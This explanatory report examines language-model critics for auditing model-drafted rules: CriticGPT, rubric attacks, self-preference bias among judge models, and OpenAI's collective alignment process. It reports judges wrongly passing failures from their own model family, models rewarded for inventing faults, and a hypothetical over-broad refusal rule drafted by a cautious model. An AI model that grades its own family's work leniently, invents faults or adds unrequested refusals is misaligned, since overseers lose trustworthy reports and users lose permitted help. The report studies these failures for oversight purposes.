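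During training, CriticGPT also learned not to report kinds of errors that contractors rarely inserted, so its lead over ChatGPT was larger on inserted bugs than on natural ones. A critic trained only on sub-rules with planted contradictions might similarly stop reporting omissions.

### Trading missed faults against invented ones

A critic that makes more claims tends to catch more bugs and invent more of them. OpenAI's team controlled this tradeoff with a search method. The model must begin by highlighting a passage of the code, which forces it to comment on something specific. It writes four possible continuations, and the reward model keeps the best two. The process repeats for four rounds and produces 28 candidate critiques. The method then selects the candidate with the highest value of

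reward model score + λ × number of highlighted passages

where λ (lambda) is a number the developer sets. A higher λ favors longer critiques that miss less but contain more false claims, and a lower λ favors short, cautious ones. Developers can change it without retraining the critic. For the same number of false claims, teams of people and CriticGPT wrote more complete critiques than the critic could at any setting.

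OpenAI's team did not know which balance was best for training models. For sub-rules, the choice probably depends on how many there are and how much harm a bad one could do. A reviewer with 40 sub-rules can manage a high λ, but 25 false reports for every real one would quickly exhaust a reviewer with 400.

### How far the results from code carry over

Some evidence suggests that CriticGPT could help with tasks other than code. The researchers ran it on answers from ChatGPT's training data, mostly not about code, that a contractor had rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer with its critique, and in 24% of those cases they found that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When second contractors checked "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings to only 6%. The comparison isn't quite even, since the 24% covers only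 answers that CriticGPT had flagged, but it does show that a critic can direct reviewers to approved work that deserves another look.

An earlier critic didn't help with a harder task. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide, without running the code, which of two solutions to a competitive programming problem worked, and a model's critiques made no significant difference. The researchers suspect this was because they had sampled many solutions to find pairs that were this hard to tell apart, but only one critique of each solution. This is another reason to run a critic several times, at least on the hardest rules.

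OpenAI also warns that its work focused on errors a critic can point out in one place. Overreach and contradiction are often errors of this kind, but omissions and conflicts are not, so the CriticGPT results provide less evidence about omissions and conflicts.

These results are also relevant to the dispute over same-family checking. OpenAI built CriticGPT on GPT-4 and used it to check ChatGPT's code. Reviewers did better with CriticGPT's help even though the writer and the checker came from the same family. In the summary study, the same model wrote and checked the summaries. Neither study compared its critic with an equally capable one from another family, which might have helped more.

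### Why measuring a critic requires known errors

A critic can reject a faulty text for the wrong reason. Suppose it correctly calls the rule about factual errors unfaithful, but its reason is that honesty never requires an assistant to correct a user. A reviewer who followed that reasoning might remove corrections that honesty does require. Researchers can't detect this mistake by counting correct verdicts. They also need to know what the real error is.

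In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) collected long solutions to problems in medicine, science, law, programming and other fields, with the errors marked or described by experts. They scored models separately on recognizing a flawed solution and on naming the right flaw. On difficult science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling sound solutions from flawed ones, but worse at naming the error.

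Recchia and colleagues used general-purpose models from 2024 and 2025 without training them as critics, and the best models matched or beat human experts on several sets of problems. On medical questions chosen to be difficult, the best model named the error 80% of the time, compared with 34% for a single clinician. The set on US contract and evidence law is probably the closest to an audit of rules. On that set, which is small, the best model named 82% of the errors and the experts named 59%. The best models only roughly matched the experts in surgery and in Lojban, an invented language. A Claude model judged whether each description of an error matched the expert's, which could have favored the way some models explain errors.

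Both models and people did badly on one task that resembles checking a critic's report. They read arguments that reached the right verdict about a program but misidentified its errors, and had to explain what was wrong with each argument. The best model's explanations matched the reference 40% of the time, and the human experts' matched it 26% of the time. Some mismatches may be different descriptions of the same problem. Still, the result weakens the claim that reports are easy to check, because a correct conclusion can make a bad reason hard to notice.

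Training can encourage bad reasons of this kind. A model trained only to give flawed mathematical proofs the right score can earn full reward even if it invents the faults it lists. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes using a second model to check whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. An audit could include a similar check before a person reads the report.

### Critics of prose since 2025

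*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul et al., 2025) describes the largest trial on prose, which took place at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. The team randomly selected half of about 45,000 reviews of submitted papers to receive a model's feedback on vague criticisms, misunderstandings and rude remarks. Of the reviewers who received feedback, 27% revised their review, compared with 9% in the control group. Researchers who did not know which version was which found the revised reviews clearer and more informative.

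Each set of comments took five model calls and cost about 50 cents. One of the calls removed petty complaints that might annoy reviewers. The trial shows that people will act on a model's criticism of their writing, but it did not measure how many errors they found. The reviewers were also revising their own text, whereas an auditor checks text that a model wrote.

Other researchers have planted errors in scientific papers to measure directly how well reviewers find them. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes an automatic reviewer designed to understand a paper in detail before criticizing it. It had the highest detection rate of the systems compared, and researchers who tried it thought it would help their work. But attempts to manipulate automatic reviewers often succeeded, including against this one. A drafted rule could contain text that misleads a critic in the same way, although a developer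 who controls the drafting model has less reason to expect it.

### Critics that attack a rubric

The studies above concern summaries, code, solutions and papers. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is closer to auditing sub-rules, because it describes a system that criticizes and repairs the criteria in a model-written rubric.

The system, RubricArmor, looks for a bad answer that would pass the rubric. For example, if a rubric for a question about France's capital checks only that the answer names Paris, an attacking model could write that Paris is the capital of France and is in Asia. If the answer meets every criterion and another model also classifies it as seriously defective, a repair model revises the rubric. RubricArmor accepts the revision only if the bad answer now fails a criterion and a reviewing model finds that the other valid criteria are intact. This repeats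 for up to seven rounds.

The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better, and counted how often the rubric gave that answer the higher score. When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite drafted, attacked and repaired the rubrics, accuracy rose from 70.1% to 77.1%. When the same model only described possible defects, without writing an answer to demonstrate them, accuracy reached just 71.7%. On one set of difficult chat questions, this second method lowered accuracy from 74.7% to 69.1%, perhaps because repairs aimed at unconfirmed defects penalized good answers. The result supports VeriSpec's requirement that a critic have a concrete case before reporting a fault.

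Adversarial criticism therefore improves generated criteria by this measure, even when one model fills nearly every role. But the gains varied by model. On one group of tests, they ranged from less than one percentage point with GLM-5.1 to more than 11 with Gemini. Models also confirmed the defects, so the study doesn't show whether human reviewers would find more errors with the system's help.

RubricArmor's attacks also target only some of the errors an audit has to find. A bad answer that passes reveals a missing or loose criterion, but revealing overreach takes a good answer that fails, such as a balanced account of a carbon tax that breaks a rule against discussing policy. RubricArmor doesn't search for these. *Rubricon* (2026) describes a related system that partly addresses this problem by removing misaligned criteria as well as adding missing ones.

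An attacking model can only exploit gaps it recognizes. When Zhang and colleagues compared ways of drafting rubrics, the method that recovered the most expert criteria started from broad, human-written criteria. A critic looking for omissions might also do better if it started from a reviewer's own list of what the rules should cover.

### Is fidelity too subjective for a critic?

Most of this evidence comes from tasks with right answers, such as checking whether code works. It may apply less well to auditing rules, because people can disagree about whether a sub-rule is faithful to a principle such as "be fair".

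The CriticGPT study suggests that code is less clear-cut than this. When contractors compared two critiques of ordinary faulty code from ChatGPT, they often disagreed about which was better. They agreed significantly more on code with an inserted bug, where they had a description of the bug. They also agreed more on whether a critique mentioned that bug than on whether it contained petty complaints or covered everything important. Knowing the bug seems to explain much of the agreement, although inserted bugs were also more severe, which may have made the choice easier. In the summary study, where people had no such description for most faults, they agreed about 75% of the time on which of two critiques was more helpful.

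Auditors can create the same kind of reference for rules. They could take a sub-rule that everyone accepts, such as one that requires presenting the main positions on a disputed policy, widen it to cover every question about government, record the change, and check whether a critique mentions it. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) describes a similar test with scientific papers, in which one type of planted error makes a claim stronger than the results support. Reviewers can agree that a critic caught a change like this even if they disagree about the finer points of balance.

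*PReMISE* (2026) warns that judges can agree on a flawed interpretation, so agreement alone would not prove that a rule is faithful. Planting errors also helps with this problem, because the auditor knows what changed and doesn't have to rely on a majority vote.

This method does not work for open choices between readings. Saunders and colleagues accept that on subjective tasks any text may be open to criticism, though they suggest a critic could still help each person find the objections that matter to them. A critic that objects to the equal-space rule, for example, has neither found an error nor invented one. An audit should record that report separately, because counting it as a correct finding or a false alarm would distort the critic's precision.

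## The case against letting one model family draft and check

Suppose a model has learned to treat politics as a risky subject. A developer asks it to turn "give balanced information on political questions" into rules, and one of the rules it drafts is "Refuse every question that touches government policy." The developer then has another model from the same family check the rules for errors. If that model learned the same caution, it may not flag this rule. The human reviewer gets a list of faults in other rules and assumes this one passed.

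People who object to same-family checking worry about the errors the critic fails to report. These omissions can even make the audit worse than having no critic, because a reviewer will probably read a rule less carefully if they think a critic has cleared it.

Suppose a critic usually finds six out of ten faulty rules, but only three out of ten when its own model family drafted them. If a draft contains ten faulty rules, the critic will then miss seven instead of four. Its precision, the share of reported faults that are real, could stay the same, so measuring precision might not reveal the extra misses.

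A critic from the drafter's own model family can still be useful, as CriticGPT was, but the objection is that an equally capable critic from another family would find more problems. A same-family critic might share the drafter's misreadings or judge its work too leniently. Researchers have mostly studied leniency, and they have studied it in models that score answers rather than in critics that compare a rule with its source.

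### Why a model might favor its own family's text

A model may favor its own writing because it recognizes it. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng gave pairs of news summaries to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 and asked each model which summary was better and, separately, which one it had written. GPT-4 picked out its own summaries 73.5% of the time. They then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own text, and the better a model became at this, the more strongly it preferred that text.

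They also labeled the summaries with their sources, then swapped the labels. On one of two sets of news articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to favoring the summary falsely labeled as theirs. On the other set, the labels made no clear difference. The researchers acknowledge that a correlation does not prove that recognition causes the preference. Some of these preferences also depended on the order of the summaries. When the two summaries swapped places, Llama 2 changed its choice 89% of the time and GPT-4 changed its choice 25% of the time.

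A second explanation is that a model may favor text with low *perplexity*, a measure of how surprising the text is to the model, even when it doesn't recognize the text as its own. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity for it. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compared models' verdicts with people's on pairs of chatbot answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's.

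The researchers could not get perplexity figures for GPT-4, so they looked for the cause in six smaller models. Four of the six favored predictable text more strongly than people did, about equally whether or not they had written it. If familiarity is the cause, switching to another company's model may not help much, because the same phrasing can be familiar to models from different companies. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) makes this argument about feedback on students' work, which is closer to a critic's report than a chatbot answer is. Compared with human experts, models gave higher scores to feedback they had written and lower scores to feedback from teaching assistants.

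A preference can also pass from one model to another through training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained small "student" models on each set of answers, then had the large models judge the students against each other. Their leakage score measures how much better a student does with the judge that taught it. If two judges each give 60% of the wins to their own student and 40% to the other's, each student averages 50%. The score is then 20%, because 60 is 20% more than 50.

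For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score depended on how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data.

| Relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
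| Same family, different series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

So a model's company is only a rough guide to its independence. A drafter from another company could share the checker's preferences if it learned from the checker's output, while two distant versions from one company may share few preferences. The score was also close to zero when the judges were GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Perhaps neither judge favored its own student, but the score compares the judges with each other, so it would also be low if both liked the same things.

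The judges could not recognize their students' answers when asked directly, so recognition does not explain this result. A small classifier could tell the three students' answers apart 82% of the time, which suggests that the students picked up traces of their teachers' style. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove stylistic habits, the score for one pair of judges fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The bias was strongest on subjective questions and weakest on those with a definite answer, such as mathematics. It could therefore be strong when models check rules, since fidelity often depends on interpretation.

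### Grading one criterion at a time

The closest study to a rule-by-rule audit is *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026). In it, 12 models answered questions and graded all the answers, including their own, against lists of criteria. For each criterion, the grading model decided only whether the answer met it. One might expect such a narrow question to leave little room for favoritism.

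The researchers looked at the criteria that an answer really failed and counted how often the judge marked them as met. Write O(J, G) for the share of model G's failures that judge J wrongly passes. The measure of self-preference is then:

ratio for J = O(J, J) ÷ (average of O(J, G) over all models G outside J's family)

Suppose a judge wrongly passes 30 out of 100 failures in its own answers, and an average of 20 out of 100 in answers from unrelated models. Its ratio is 30 ÷ 20, or 1.5. A ratio of 1 means the judge wrongly passes its own failures as often as those of unrelated models, so a judge that passes many failures from every model can still have a ratio of 1.

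Two of the three benchmarks have objective answers. IFEval contains instructions that a program can verify, such as avoiding commas. In LiveCodeBench, models write code, and each criterion is whether the code passes a particular test. The third, HealthBench, scores medical answers against physicians' criteria, some of which are subjective, such as those about tone. It has no answer key for whether a response meets each criterion, so the researchers used the majority vote of five models, one from each family.

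These are the ratios for seven of the 12 judges.

| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.15 | 1.71 | 0.90 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |

On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but the difference was statistically clear for only two of them. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 is based on just seven wrongly passed failures out of 32. The bias was much clearer on LiveCodeBench, although Qwen 3 235B and Gemma 3 27B showed no sign of it. On HealthBench, both Llama models were harder on themselves than on others. These results don't show that every model favors itself.

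Using a vote of five models as the answer key probably hides some of the bias on HealthBench, because the vote includes each judge's own family. When the researchers removed that family from the vote, GPT-oss-120B's ratio rose from 1.00 to 1.26 and GPT-5's from 1.54 to 1.67, while Claude Sonnet's hardly changed. After adjusting for general strictness, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 more points out of 100 than the original vote did, and Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, gave itself almost 11 more.

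Results for related models matter as much for an audit, because the drafter and checker will often be different models from one family. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 wrongly passed failed outputs from GPT-oss-120B, also an OpenAI model, about 12 times as often as those from unrelated models. The same ratio for the two Claude models judging each other was 1.6 to 1.7 on LiveCodeBench but about 0.9 on HealthBench. Using a different model from the drafter's family as the checker therefore doesn't reliably avoid the problem.

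### What a ratio of 20 means

GPT-5 was the most accurate of the 12 judges on LiveCodeBench, with 97% of its verdicts correct, and it also had by far the highest ratio. It rarely passed other models' faulty code, so even a moderate number of mistakes about its own code produced a very high ratio.

| Judge on LiveCodeBench | Accuracy | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Ratio |
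|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 38.0% (128 of 337) | 1.9% | 20.15 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 38.0% (396 of 1,042) | 22.3% | 1.71 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 77% | 79.2% (2,300 of 2,905) | 67.8% | 1.17 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 65% | 6.3% (60 of 953) | 7.6% | 0.83 |

The ratio depends heavily on its small denominator. If GPT-5 had passed 3% of other models' failures instead of 1.9%, its ratio would have been below 13 without any change in how it treated its own code. GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 failures in its own code, but these are only about 2% of all the tests of that code, because most of it worked.

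A developer choosing a checker should therefore look at the share of faults it misses as well as the ratio. Llama 4 Scout's ratio is close to 1, but it missed four out of five of its own failures and most of the other models'. Claude Haiku and GPT-5 missed the same share of their own failures, but Claude Haiku's ratio is less than a tenth of GPT-5's. Qwen 3 235B missed very few failures, but its accuracy was low, so it must have rejected a lot of working code. In an audit, a critic like that would overwhelm the reviewer with false alarms.

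Still, GPT-5's 38% miss rate on its own code is a problem for anyone who wants it to check its own family's work. A developer who had measured its miss rate on other models' code would have expected about 2%. If critics of rules behave the same way, testing a critic on rules drafted by another family would badly overstate how well it checks rules drafted by its own.

### Are strong models' mistakes just harder to see?

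GPT-5's code passed 94% of the tests, so its remaining mistakes may be subtle ones that any judge would miss. Weaker models also make obvious mistakes, which are easy to catch. This difference could produce a high ratio without any favoritism.

Pombal and colleagues checked how much of this effect difficulty explains by grouping answers according to how accurately the 12 judges graded them, then calculating the ratio within each group. GPT-5's ratio was 20 across all answers, about 14 in the hardest group, about 15 in the next and 7 in the one after that. In the easiest group, GPT-5 passed none of its own failures. GPT-oss-120B's ratio was 6 across all answers but 1.1 in the hardest group, so difficulty explains much more of the effect for that model, at least on the hardest answers.

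They also compared GPT-5 with one rival at a time, using only tests that both models had failed. GPT-5 was still about five times as likely to approve its own failed program as Claude Sonnet's, and 12 times as likely to approve its own as Qwen 3 235B's. This control is imperfect because two programs can fail the same test, one with an obvious error and the other with a subtle one. Researchers also disagree about whether the remaining gap reflects favoritism or a judge's inability to grade problems it could not solve. Either way, the missed errors are a problem for the person relying on the checker.

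The study also provides some evidence about what causes the bias. The researchers asked nine of the judges whether they had written each answer. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for answers the judges recognized as their own and 0.72 for those they did not. The ratio was still 1.48 when comparing only answers that a judge found highly predictable, so familiar wording does not seem to explain all of the bias. On HealthBench, the ratio was close to 1 even when the judges recognized their own answers.

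More reasoning didn't remove the bias either. On IFEval, Claude Sonnet's accuracy rose from 84% to about 92% when it reasoned before grading, but its ratio also rose, from 0.98 to about 1.6. GPT-5's ratio stayed between about 1.5 and 1.7 at every level of effort. The estimates are imprecise, but they don't suggest that a developer could fix the bias by having the checker reason for longer.

### A committee of five families

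The obvious remedy is to have several families vote. Pombal and colleagues formed a committee of the largest judge from each of the five families and took the majority verdict on each criterion. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio fell from 20.15 to 4.18 for GPT-5's answers and from 1.78 to 1.29 for Claude Sonnet's. The committee was harder on answers from Llama 4 Maverick and Gemma 3 27B than on those from unrelated models, with ratios of 0.48 and 0.41. On IFEval, none of the individual reductions was statistically clear.

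The committee still passed GPT-5's failures about four times as often as those of unrelated models. GPT-5 had only one of the five votes, so it could not have produced this result alone. The judges tended to make some of the same mistakes, and a majority vote can't correct an error that most voters share. GPT-5's failures may also have been harder to spot, as the previous comparisons suggest.

It is less clear why the committee helps. The researchers attribute the benefit mostly to the quality of the judges and less to mixing families. But the analysis they cite predicts the members' average ratio when they work alone, not the ratio of the committee's vote, so it can't show how much a developer gains by adding another family instead of a better judge.

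Voting also suits judges better than critics, because a majority vote would discard a fault that only one critic described. An audit could instead keep every report and use disagreement to decide where a person should look first. This fits another result from the study, that removing the criteria on which judges agreed least reduced self-preference.

### Evidence from other judges

The same bias appears in recent models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, answer 620 medical questions from practicing doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model wrote which.

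The researchers separated bias from quality by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. If a model ranks its own answer second and the other seven judges rank it fourth on average, the bias is two places. All eight models favored themselves, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

These figures understate the bias of the best model, Claude Opus 5. The other judges already ranked its answers about second on average, so when it judged its own answers, it could raise them by only about one place. It raised them by 0.97 places, nearly the maximum.

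Hiding who wrote each answer is no protection, since showing the judges the names reduced the bias by 0.09 places. Removing the scoring criteria also did little, leaving a bias of 1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions. Whether judges ranked or scored the answers made more difference. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than outsiders did but scored them lower than outsiders did, so a developer who looked only at the scores would have concluded that Terra was hard on itself.

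In the medical study, judges ranked their own family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. That average includes each model's ranking of its own answer, so it doesn't show how a judge ranks the other model in its family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes a design that avoids this problem by never letting a judge score its own output. The medical study also lacks a finished review by physicians, so it shows that judges disagree in ways that favor their own families, but not which judges are right.

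Human ratings can help with that. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected 5,364 answers and summaries from nine models and had three people rate each one. They then estimated how much a judge adds to the score of its own work. In simplified form:

judge's score = a + b × human score + γ (if the judge wrote it) + λ (if a relative wrote it)

Here a is the judge's general leniency, and b is how closely it follows human opinion. The bonus γ (gamma) measures self-preference, and the bonus λ (lambda) measures family preference. For example, if a is 0, b is 0.8 and γ is 0.25, the judge will give an unrelated model's answer 0.4 and its own 0.65 when people rate both at 0.5.

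The real bonuses were much smaller, typically around 0.02 on a scale where most scores fell between 0.9 and 1. A bonus that size can change which of two similar models ranks first, but it would rarely make a bad answer score as a good one. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored their own answers, and GPT and Claude judges also favored answers from other models in their families. The Llama and Mistral judges showed no family preference, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low.

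Of the six qualities that people and models rated, the nearest to fidelity was faithfulness, meaning whether the output reflects the input without adding unrelated material. On faithfulness, Mistral Large favored its own output more than it did on most other qualities, while Llama 3 8B rated its own output especially harshly. If faithfulness is a guide, a developer can't assume that a same-family critic will be lenient about overreach, because that depends on the model.

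*CAREBench* (2026) found a modest bias of the same kind in a test of child safety. Judge models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were somewhat less likely to call an answer unacceptable if it came from their own family, after allowing for how strict each judge was and how often each model failed.

### When one family writes the test and grades it

One model family often does more than one job, as the GPT-5 models did in OpenAI's Model Spec tests. A bias in the first job could add to a bias in the second.

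Xu, Agrawal and colleagues measured this with translation in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025). Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote passages in languages such as Bemba and Aymara, and all three translated every passage into English. The researchers first had an independent program score the translations, so that any bias could come only from the choice of passages. They then had the model that wrote the passages score the translations as well. The table shows how many places higher each model ranked among the three on its own test than on its rivals' tests.

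| Model | Wrote the test only | Wrote and graded the test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.09 | 0.55 |

The bias grew for all three models when they did both jobs, and on average each model ranked itself first. Xu and colleagues trace part of the problem to repetitive writing. In languages they know less well, models repeat a small set of phrases, and each model translates its own phrases better than its rivals do. Choosing the most varied passages reduced this bias. *Silencer* (2025) also found several causes of bias in model-written tests and concluded that developers need more than one remedy.

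The effect was much weaker when the models wrote in languages they know well. The bias was small and inconsistent when they translated from English into Bemba or Aymara. It was close to zero for Gemini and Claude with chatbot questions in English and Korean, although GPT-4.1 still favored itself by about 0.2 places. Using one model family to both draft and check rules may therefore be less risky for developers who work in English. Those who collect principles from the public in many languages should be more careful, especially if the same model drafts the rules in a language it writes poorly.

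### From scoring answers to checking rules

The judges in these studies scored answers to users' questions, usually against criteria that someone else had set. No study gave a critic a drafted rule and its source principle. A critic of rules has to interpret the principle for itself, which leaves more room for it to misread the principle in the same way as the drafter. If both take "balanced" to mean "cautious", the critic can apply the principle strictly and still pass the refusal rule.

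*Chain-of-Models* (2026) comes a little closer, because it tests models that audit another model's judgments. Qwen2.5-72B answered 66.5% of factual questions correctly when the prompt included a misleading appeal to authority. Adding an auditor from the same family raised this to 74%. An auditor from another family did better than a same-family one on three of the four kinds of misleading cue, though the best auditor varied by cue. The task was still to answer questions, and the errors came from cues planted in the prompts, not from a drafter's habits.

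VeriSpec's burden of proof would not solve this problem, because it applies only when a critic reports a fault. A developer could require the critic to quote support for every rule and show the hardest case it tried, even when it finds no fault. A lenient critic might still quote "balanced" in support of the refusal rule, but the reviewer could then question that weak argument.

A developer could also try to correct the bias directly. Li and colleagues tested several corrections on answers that people had already compared, and measured how much a judge's mistakes favored a related model. Neither changing the judge's prompt nor paraphrasing the answers helped, even though removing stylistic habits had reduced leakage in their earlier experiment. Adjusting the judge's scores with a separate set of examples worked best, reducing the measure from 17.8 to 7.3. Because that method works on scores,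 it could correct a judge that rates rules too generously, but it could not supply a fault that a critic never wrote down.

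## The case for keeping people in charge of the wording

Even a critic with no bias toward its own model family could not determine whether "balanced" means equal space for every position or space in proportion to the evidence. The people who endorsed the principle may have meant one of these, or they may never have thought about it. Somebody has to choose, and the choice affects every answer a developer scores with the resulting rule.

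People who want human control of the wording object when a model's sentence becomes a rule only because no other model found fault with it. They may not object to models drafting rules or looking for errors in them.

### Knowing what people meant and having the right to decide

This position combines a claim about knowledge with a claim about authority. The first is that the people who endorsed a principle know best what they meant by it, so a doubtful sub-rule should go back to them. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) similarly describes the intended interpretation of the Model Spec, available during internal review, as the "gold-standard" one.

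Better critics would weaken the claim about knowledge, but the claim about authority would hold even if a model could predict people's views perfectly. If a town had a model that could predict how each resident would vote on a new parking rule, most residents would still expect to vote. Some might change their minds after reading the exact text or hearing a neighbor's objection, and the losing side would have less reason to accept a rule they had no chance to vote on. Similarly, a model's accurate prediction that people would approve of a sub-rule is not their approval. This is an argument from legitimacy, meaning that people have reason to accept a rule partly because of how it was chosen.

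OpenAI adds that writing such choices down forces anyone who changes them to do so openly. Any OpenAI employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, dozens have written parts of it, and staff from across the company approve the final updates. If models both wrote and approved the sub-rules, the text could still be public, but no person could explain why a rule was worded as it was.

### How OpenAI collected public views

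OpenAI's collective alignment project shows how much interpretation it takes to turn people's opinions into a written rule. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. They all read English but could explain their choices in their native language.

OpenAI did not ask participants to read the Model Spec. Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people disagree about the right answer. Every prompt came with four responses, three written to reflect different opinions and one from GPT-4o. Participants ranked the responses and explained their ranking. They also rated criteria for a good response and could add their own.

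To compare these rankings with the Model Spec, the researchers built a Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model that reads the document and ranks the same four responses. When the ranker used GPT-5 Thinking, participants agreed with it about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

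The 80% figure measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the Model Spec, and OpenAI acknowledges that another model might interpret it differently. For example, the instruction to "generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum" can support several rankings of the same responses. The ranker's training also included data on human preferences, which probably influenced its interpretation, so some of the agreement may come from that training. Having the same model rank the responses without the Spec would show how much.

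### Two ways to turn opinions into rules

OpenAI tried two methods of proposing changes where participants and the ranker disagreed most.

| | Fully automated loop | Human-first loop |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes a change | A reasoning model, using participants' rankings and written reasons | A researcher, after reviewing participants' preferences as a whole |
| How the proposal is tested | The ranker applies the revised document, and the loop keeps changes that bring its rankings closer to participants' | A reasoning model judges whether participants' written reasons support the change, refute it or do not comment on it |
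| Main advantage | It can handle input from many people | A researcher can notice what people imply |
| Main weakness | Results can change with the model used as the ranker | A researcher can't do this for a much larger group |

The automated test scores a sentence by its effect on the ranker, so a sentence can score well without capturing what people meant. In an invented example, participants prefer the shorter answers about a conspiracy theory because the longer ones sound condescending. A model proposes the rule "Keep answers about conspiracy theories under 100 words." The ranker's choices now match participants' choices more often, so the loop keeps the rule. But the participants hadn't objected to length, and the rule would also forbid a detailed, respectful answer they might have liked best.

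The researchers gave the proposing model conversations in large batches and also one at a time. Batches could reveal broad patterns and single conversations allowed closer attention, but the resulting proposals overlapped substantially.

In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the assistant to consider indirect signs that a user was suicidal, but the automated loop missed this. It is a single case, and OpenAI does not report how much each method missed. Still, people leave this kind of meaning unstated, and missing a rule about suicidal users could cause serious harm.

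The human-first loop also relied on a model to check its proposals, and that model used indirect evidence. A participant who calls one answer "preachy" has not said whether the assistant should avoid moral comments in general. OpenAI accepts that deriving a general rule from such remarks "is not an exact science", and that finding the truth would require asking people about the proposed change and its effects on the model. It did not ask participants to check the final proposals. Such a check seems feasible, since in February 2025 OpenAI had described pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed proposed rules as well as model behavior.

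### Which people had the final say

Researchers revised the proposals by hand during internal review. Staff weighed participants' preferences against safety policy, planned product changes and risks that the survey could not reveal, such as mass political manipulation. They were less willing to change rules that rank higher in the Model Spec.

According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, OpenAI clarified that models may write political content for "an unspecified or broad audience". It declined to allow more tailored political content, despite substantial support from participants, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. It also postponed a change that would have allowed erotica for consenting adults.

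The people who controlled the wording were OpenAI's staff. That may have led to better rules, because participants judged one conversation at a time and did not have to weigh the risks to society. But the argument from legitimacy depends on which people decide. If the public endorsed a principle, a company employee's approval of a sub-rule shows that a person is responsible for the sub-rule, but does not show that the public would accept it. OpenAI recognizes part of this problem, warning that a process with many automated parts "may not offer enough legitimacy" because people can find those parts harder to interpret.

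A critic that saw only the participants' views and the rule would report the ban on tailored political content as overreach, because many participants wanted such content. It would not know that staff had overruled the public on purpose. Developers could prevent this confusion by recording, for each sub-rule, whether it follows the public's view, overrides it or fills a gap.

### How CoVal reduced 15,000 criteria to short lists

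*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a public dataset of the criteria that participants rated and wrote. For each prompt, participants saw six criteria and rated each from -10 to 10. A positive rating meant that a response should meet the criterion, and a negative rating meant that it should not. Nobody else saw the criteria a participant added, so each of those has only that participant's rating.

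Language models then removed unusable entries, including "+1", unfinished phrases and contradictions such as "be neutral and take a position on one side". About 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts remained, counting both those supplied to participants and those they wrote.

The researchers released all of these as CoVal-full, which has about 15 criteria per prompt, many of them in conflict. They also made a shorter version, CoVal-core, with a process that combined language models and human review:

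- Rewrite each criterion so that meeting it is always good. A disliked behavior becomes an instruction to avoid it.
- Merge criteria that repeat the same idea, and adjust their ratings.
- Keep up to four of the highest-rated criteria that are compatible with each other.

About 95% of the prompts ended up with four criteria, and the rest with two or three.

Even the scoring formula contains a choice about whose opinion counts. In CoVal-full, a criterion that a response meets contributes:

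average rating × (number of people who rated it)^¼

If 16 people give a criterion an average rating of 5, it contributes 5 × 2, or 10 points, while a criterion that one person writes and rates 5 contributes 5 points. Sixteen people therefore count for only twice as much as one, rather than the 16 times as much they would under a simple total of the ratings. Hitzig and colleagues accept that no way of combining preferences is uniquely correct.

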